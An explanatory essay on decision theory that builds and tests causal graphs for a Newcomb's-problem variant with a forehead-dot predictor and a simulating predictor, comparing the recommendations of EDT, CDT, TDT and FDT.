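If we forced the agent to defect, both theorists would expect the copy to keep cooperating, so tampering with one player would not show which column of the table is correct. The theorists disagree about whether an agent who decides to defect should reason as if someone had tampered with it.

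## How would one build and test the graph for a new decision problem?

Someone facing a new decision problem starts with a story rather than a graph. We will work through one case from story to decision, using a predictor who looks only at the dot on each player's forehead, from the discussion of Salamon's post. We will compare this predictor with one who simulates the player's reasoning.

Both predictors offer Newcomb's usual boxes. As before, players with a red dot have a fault that makes them answer "one box" to every question. Players with a blue dot have working brains, and all of them have taken both boxes so far. The dot predictor fills the opaque box if the dot is red. The simulator runs a copy of the player, including any fault, and fills the opaque box if the copy takes one box.

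Suppose 1,000 people have played, half of them with the fault. Either predictor would have this record:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Red dot, took one box | 500 | 0 |
| Blue dot, took both boxes | 0 | 500 |

The two predictors would disagree only about a player with a blue dot who takes one box, and no such player has turned up yet.

In the comments on *Decision theory*, the person who proposed the dots suggests that people who favour taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem are imagining this kind of predictor, because signs of a broken mind are easier to think of than detailed simulations. If so, some of the disagreement about the problem comes from people drawing different graphs.

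### Choosing the variables

Each variable should be able to vary separately from the others. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* calls two propositions logically independent if all four combinations of their truth values are possible. The fault and the red dot pass this test even though they have always occurred together, because somebody could paint a blue dot red. "The prediction was correct" fails this test if the graph already includes the choice and the prediction, because those two determine whether it is true.

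We will use six variables: the fault, the dot, the player's reasoning, the prediction, the choice and the money. "Reasoning" means the beliefs, desires and ways of thinking that the player brings to the game. The prediction determines the contents of the opaque box, so we can leave them out.

### Writing down what the missing arrows claim

For the dot predictor, we draw six arrows:

- fault → dot → prediction → money
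- fault → choice → money
- reasoning → choice

The story does not explain why the fault and the dot occur together. The fault might cause the dot, or some earlier condition might cause both. We will draw the arrow from fault to dot, but the calculations below do not depend on this choice.

The graph has six variables and six arrows, so nine of the fifteen pairs of variables have no arrow. For each of these nine, we should write down the independence we are claiming and why we believe it.

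| Pair with no arrow | Independence claimed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fault and reasoning | The fault is no guide to how the player reasons. | The fault overrides the player's answer without changing the reasoning. |
| Dot and reasoning | The colour is no guide to how the player reasons. | The colour is connected only to the fault. |
| Fault and prediction | Given the colour, the fault is no guide to the prediction. | The predictor doesn't examine the brain. |
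| Reasoning and prediction | The reasoning is no guide to the prediction. | The predictor looks at nothing that depends on the reasoning. |
| Dot and choice | Given the fault and the reasoning, the colour is no guide to the choice. | The colour has no effect on what the player does. |
| Prediction and choice | Given the fault and the reasoning, the prediction is no guide to the choice. | The predictor has left and told nobody the prediction. |
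| Fault, dot or reasoning and money (three pairs) | Given the choice and the prediction, none of these is a guide to the payout. | Only the choice and the prediction determine the payout. |

The rules of the game justify the last row. The row for reasoning and prediction depends on how the predictor works. The predictor's perfect record does not help us check that row, because every past player with a working brain took both boxes, and we have never seen what the predictor does when such a player reasons differently.

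For the simulator, we replace the arrow from dot to prediction with two others, fault → prediction and reasoning → prediction. No arrow now joins the dot and the prediction. We claim that the dot's colour gives no further information about the prediction once the fault and the reasoning are known, because the simulator bases its prediction on what the copy does, and the colour doesn't affect that.

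### Looking for correlations that survive inspection

Next, we ask what correlations would remain for someone who had inspected everything physical. Suppose an engineer examines a player, finds a blue dot and no fault, and then examines the predictor's equipment. She knows every detail of the player's reasoning but has not worked out what it will conclude, and she considers both conclusions equally likely.

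If she faces the dot predictor, she already knows the box will be empty. The prediction can't vary, so it can't be correlated with her choice, and the graph doesn't need to be changed.

If she is dealing with the simulator, she knows the parents of both the choice and the prediction, so the graph wrongly implies that the two are independent, as we saw with Andy and his simulation.

Of the three repairs for correlated error terms, we can rule out an arrow from choice to prediction because the predictor has already left. We can also rule out an arrow from prediction to choice because the player doesn't know the prediction. That leaves a common cause. The engineer has inspected all the physical ones, so we add a logical node for the output of the player's reasoning:

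reasoning → output → prediction, with output → choice

We can add the same output node to the dot predictor's graph, between the reasoning and the choice, without changing any of the graph's probabilities. The reasoning now affects other variables only through its output, so we can drop the reasoning from both graphs to keep them small. The output then has arrows to the choice and the prediction in the simulator's graph, but only to the choice in the dot predictor's graph.

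### Telling the predictors apart

We have relied on the story to tell us how each predictor works. In practice we might have only the record, and we would need to intervene to find out which graph is right:

| What we do to players with working brains | Simulator | Dot predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Paint their blue dots red before the prediction | Box empty | Box full |
| Persuade them to take one box before the prediction | Box full | Box empty |
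| Toss a coin to decide what they take, after the prediction | Right half the time | Right half the time |

The first two tests distinguish the predictors. The coin does not, but it gives us a reason to leave out an arrow from choice to prediction in both graphs.

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a related test from Yudkowsky's earlier work on TDT. Before the predictor makes its forecast, we offer a CDT agent a chance to bind itself to take one box. We also offer it a chance to bind itself not to smoke in the smoking lesion problem. It will accept the first offer and refuse the second, because only the first improves its prospects. With our two predictors, a player with a working brain who would otherwise take both boxes should pay up to $999,000 to be bound before the simulator predicts. Being bound before the dot predictor predicts would cost the player $1,000.

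MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that FDT draws an arbitrary distinction between two kinds of case. Suppose a physical trait tends to cause people to take one box and also causes money to appear in the opaque box. FDT treats this as a mere correlation and recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose instead that another agent puts the money there after seeing that the trait will make the player take one box. MacAskill expects FDT's defenders to recommend taking one box here, because somebody is making a prediction, but it is hard to see why an agent's involvement should matter so much.

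The dot predictor is an agent of this kind, and its graph has no arrow from the player's output to the prediction. We should ask whether the predictor would have acted differently if the trait had been the same but the player's reasoning had reached another conclusion. A predictor who only checks for the trait would not, while one who follows the player's reasoning to its conclusion would. MacAskill also imagines a predictor who expects Scots to take one box and the English to take both, which would have the same graph as the dot predictor. This question answers the complaint about involving an agent, but we could still be unsure about a predictor who follows only part of the player's reasoning.

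### Marking the variable the player sets

Next, we choose which variable the player sets. We compare two of Salamon's three alternatives, the physical act and the output of the reasoning. Yudkowsky explains in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* that a TDT agent conditions on what it knows about the starting state of its own computation before setting the output.

Suppose the player knows they have no fault but doesn't know which predictor is present. They assign probability q to the simulator and 1 − q to the dot predictor.

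If the player sets the output to "one box", the simulator fills the opaque box and the dot predictor leaves it empty. If the player sets it to "both boxes", both predictors leave it empty. The expected payoffs are:

- one box: q × $1,000,000 + (1 − q) × $0 = $1,000,000q
- both boxes: q × $1,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = $1,000

Taking one box is better when $1,000,000q is greater than $1,000, so the threshold is q = 0.001. The same ratio of payoffs gives EDT's accuracy threshold of 50.05% in the original problem.

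The threshold is the same for a player who isn't sure whether they have the fault. If they have it, they will take one box and receive the million whatever their reasoning concludes, so this possibility adds the same amount to the expected payoff of each output.

If the player sets only the physical act, the prediction stays as it is. The probability that the opaque box is full can depend on q, but it is the same for both acts. As in Newcomb's original problem, taking both boxes is therefore better by $1,000, and this holds at every q. The following table assumes that the player considers the simulator equally likely to have predicted either choice:

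| q | Set output: one box | Set output: both boxes | Set act: one box | Set act: both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,500 |
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

A causal decision theorist who was asked before the prediction whether to bind themselves to take one box would also use the threshold of 0.001. If asked after the prediction, they would take both boxes at every q, whereas someone who sets the output gives the same answer at both times.

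### What EDT says with and without a mirror

EDT's recommendation depends on what the player knows about the dot. Suppose first that the player has no mirror and expects to behave like past players. Everyone who took one box had the fault and found the opaque box full. Taking one box is therefore worth $1,000,000 and taking both $1,000, so EDT recommends one box at every q, even when the player is certain the dot predictor is present.

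This recommendation still holds if some players with working brains take one box. Suppose 10% of them do. Among 1,000 players, 550 would take one box, and 500 of these would have the fault, so at q = 0 taking one box would be worth about $909,000. Even if every player with a working brain took one box, it would be worth $500,000. Taking both boxes would still be worth $1,000, because only players without the fault can do so.

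If the player looks in a mirror and sees a blue dot, the choice is no longer evidence about the fault. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000, so EDT now has the same threshold of 0.001 as a theory that sets the output.

No player with a blue dot has ever taken one box, and Yudkowsky and Soares define EDT to exclude any act with probability zero. If this record makes the player certain that they will take both boxes, EDT excludes taking one, so they would take both even at q = 0.9, when one box would be worth $900,000. Assigning any positive probability to taking one box avoids this problem.

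The player can also find out whether they have the fault without a mirror. People with the fault answer "one box" to every question, so anyone who has answered a question with their own name does not have it. Eells relied on this kind of self-knowledge. Once players know whether they have the fault, their choice is no longer evidence about the dot predictor's forecast but, as with Andy, it is still evidence about the simulator's.

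Some agents lack this self-knowledge. Yudkowsky notes in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that TDT as formulated doesn't cover an agent who can't observe its own utility function. The theory must be extended before it applies to such agents.

When the dot predictor is certain to be present, an EDT player should want the mirror. A player with a working brain takes one box and gets nothing without the mirror, but takes both and gets $1,000 with it. Half of all players have working brains, so the mirror is worth $500 on average. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent facing transparent boxes would instead pay for a blindfold. The predictor in that problem forecasts what the agent will do after seeing the money, while the dot predictor's forecast is the same whether or not the player looks in a mirror.

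### Adding the missing arrows one at a time

Haber and colleagues' DAGWOOD procedure lists the omissions that could undermine an estimate. We can make a similar list of omissions that could reverse a choice. We start with the dot predictor's graph and a player who knows they have no fault. In this case, the recommendation is to take both boxes, whether the player sets the output or the act. Then we add each missing arrow separately and check whether the recommendation can change to taking one box.

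| Added arrow | Can it change the choice if the player sets the output? | Can it change the choice if the player sets the act? |
|---|---|---|
| Fault → output | No | No |
| Dot → output | No | No |
| Fault → prediction | No | No |
| Dot → choice | No | No |
| Prediction → choice | No | No |
| Fault → money | Only if it changes what the extra box is worth | Only if it changes what the extra box is worth |
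| Dot → money | Only if it changes what the extra box is worth | Only if it changes what the extra box is worth |
| Output → money | Yes, if concluding "one box" earns a bonus of more than $1,000 | No |
| Output → prediction | Yes | No |
| Choice → prediction | Yes | Yes |

The answers for dot → choice and prediction → choice assume that players still usually act on the conclusions they reach. In MacAskill's example of such an influence, the predictor paints the transparent box the player's favourite colour, making it hard to leave behind. The predictor's act then affects the choice, but the player's reasoning still has no effect on the contents of the opaque box.

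An arrow from output to money would mean that someone pays players for their reasoning as well as for what they take. Yudkowsky and Soares consider such problems unfair. They imagine a predictor who rewards exactly those agents who follow the rule of always picking the alphabetically first act. Success in that game would not be a reason to adopt the rule. They argue that Newcomb's problem is different because the predictor responds only to what the agent will take.

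A player who sets the output should be most careful about the arrow from output to prediction. Salamon suggested that the dot predictor based its rule on what players who reason like this one would do. If the probability of this is s, setting the output to "one box" is worth $1,000,000s, so the player should take one box if s is greater than 0.001. They can safely leave out the arrow only if they are at least 99.9% sure that the rule has some other origin.

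Salamon points out that an agent who sets its own physical makeup might also take one box here. To do so, it would have to imagine having a different makeup before the predictor noticed the pattern in the dots.

The arrow from choice to prediction matters whichever variable the player sets. It belongs in the graph if the predictor secretly waits to see what the player takes before filling the box. With the usual payoffs, a player who sets the act should take one box if the probability that the predictor waits is greater than 0.001.

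### Which steps can evidence settle?

We can test most of the graph. We can tamper with the variables to see whether they can vary separately, paint the dots and persuade the players to see what the predictor responds to, and toss a coin to see whether the prediction follows a choice that somebody else imposes. The engineer can inspect each player and then compare predictions with choices to find out whether any correlation remains.

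None of these tests changes the output of the player's reasoning without also changing the reasoning. When we persuade a player to take one box, we change the reasoning before the simulator copies it. Causal decision theorists can accept every result and still say that a player who starts deliberating after the prediction should set only the act. To recommend setting the output, we need a prior view about what an agent controls and the missing account of how to reason about outputs the player's program will not give.

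Even someone who sets the act could take one box if they held a different view of causation. According to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, the philosopher Huw Price claims that anyone who believes the box's contents depend evidentially on their choice must also believe that they depend on it causally. This would put an arrow from choice to prediction in the simulator's graph. The coin test seems to count against that arrow, since the simulator is right only half the time when a coin decides. But someone who shares Price's view could reply that the player didn't reach the coin's choice by deliberating. In the dot predictor's graph, the view adds no arrow for a player who has seen their blue dot, because taking one box would no longer be evidence that the opaque box is full.
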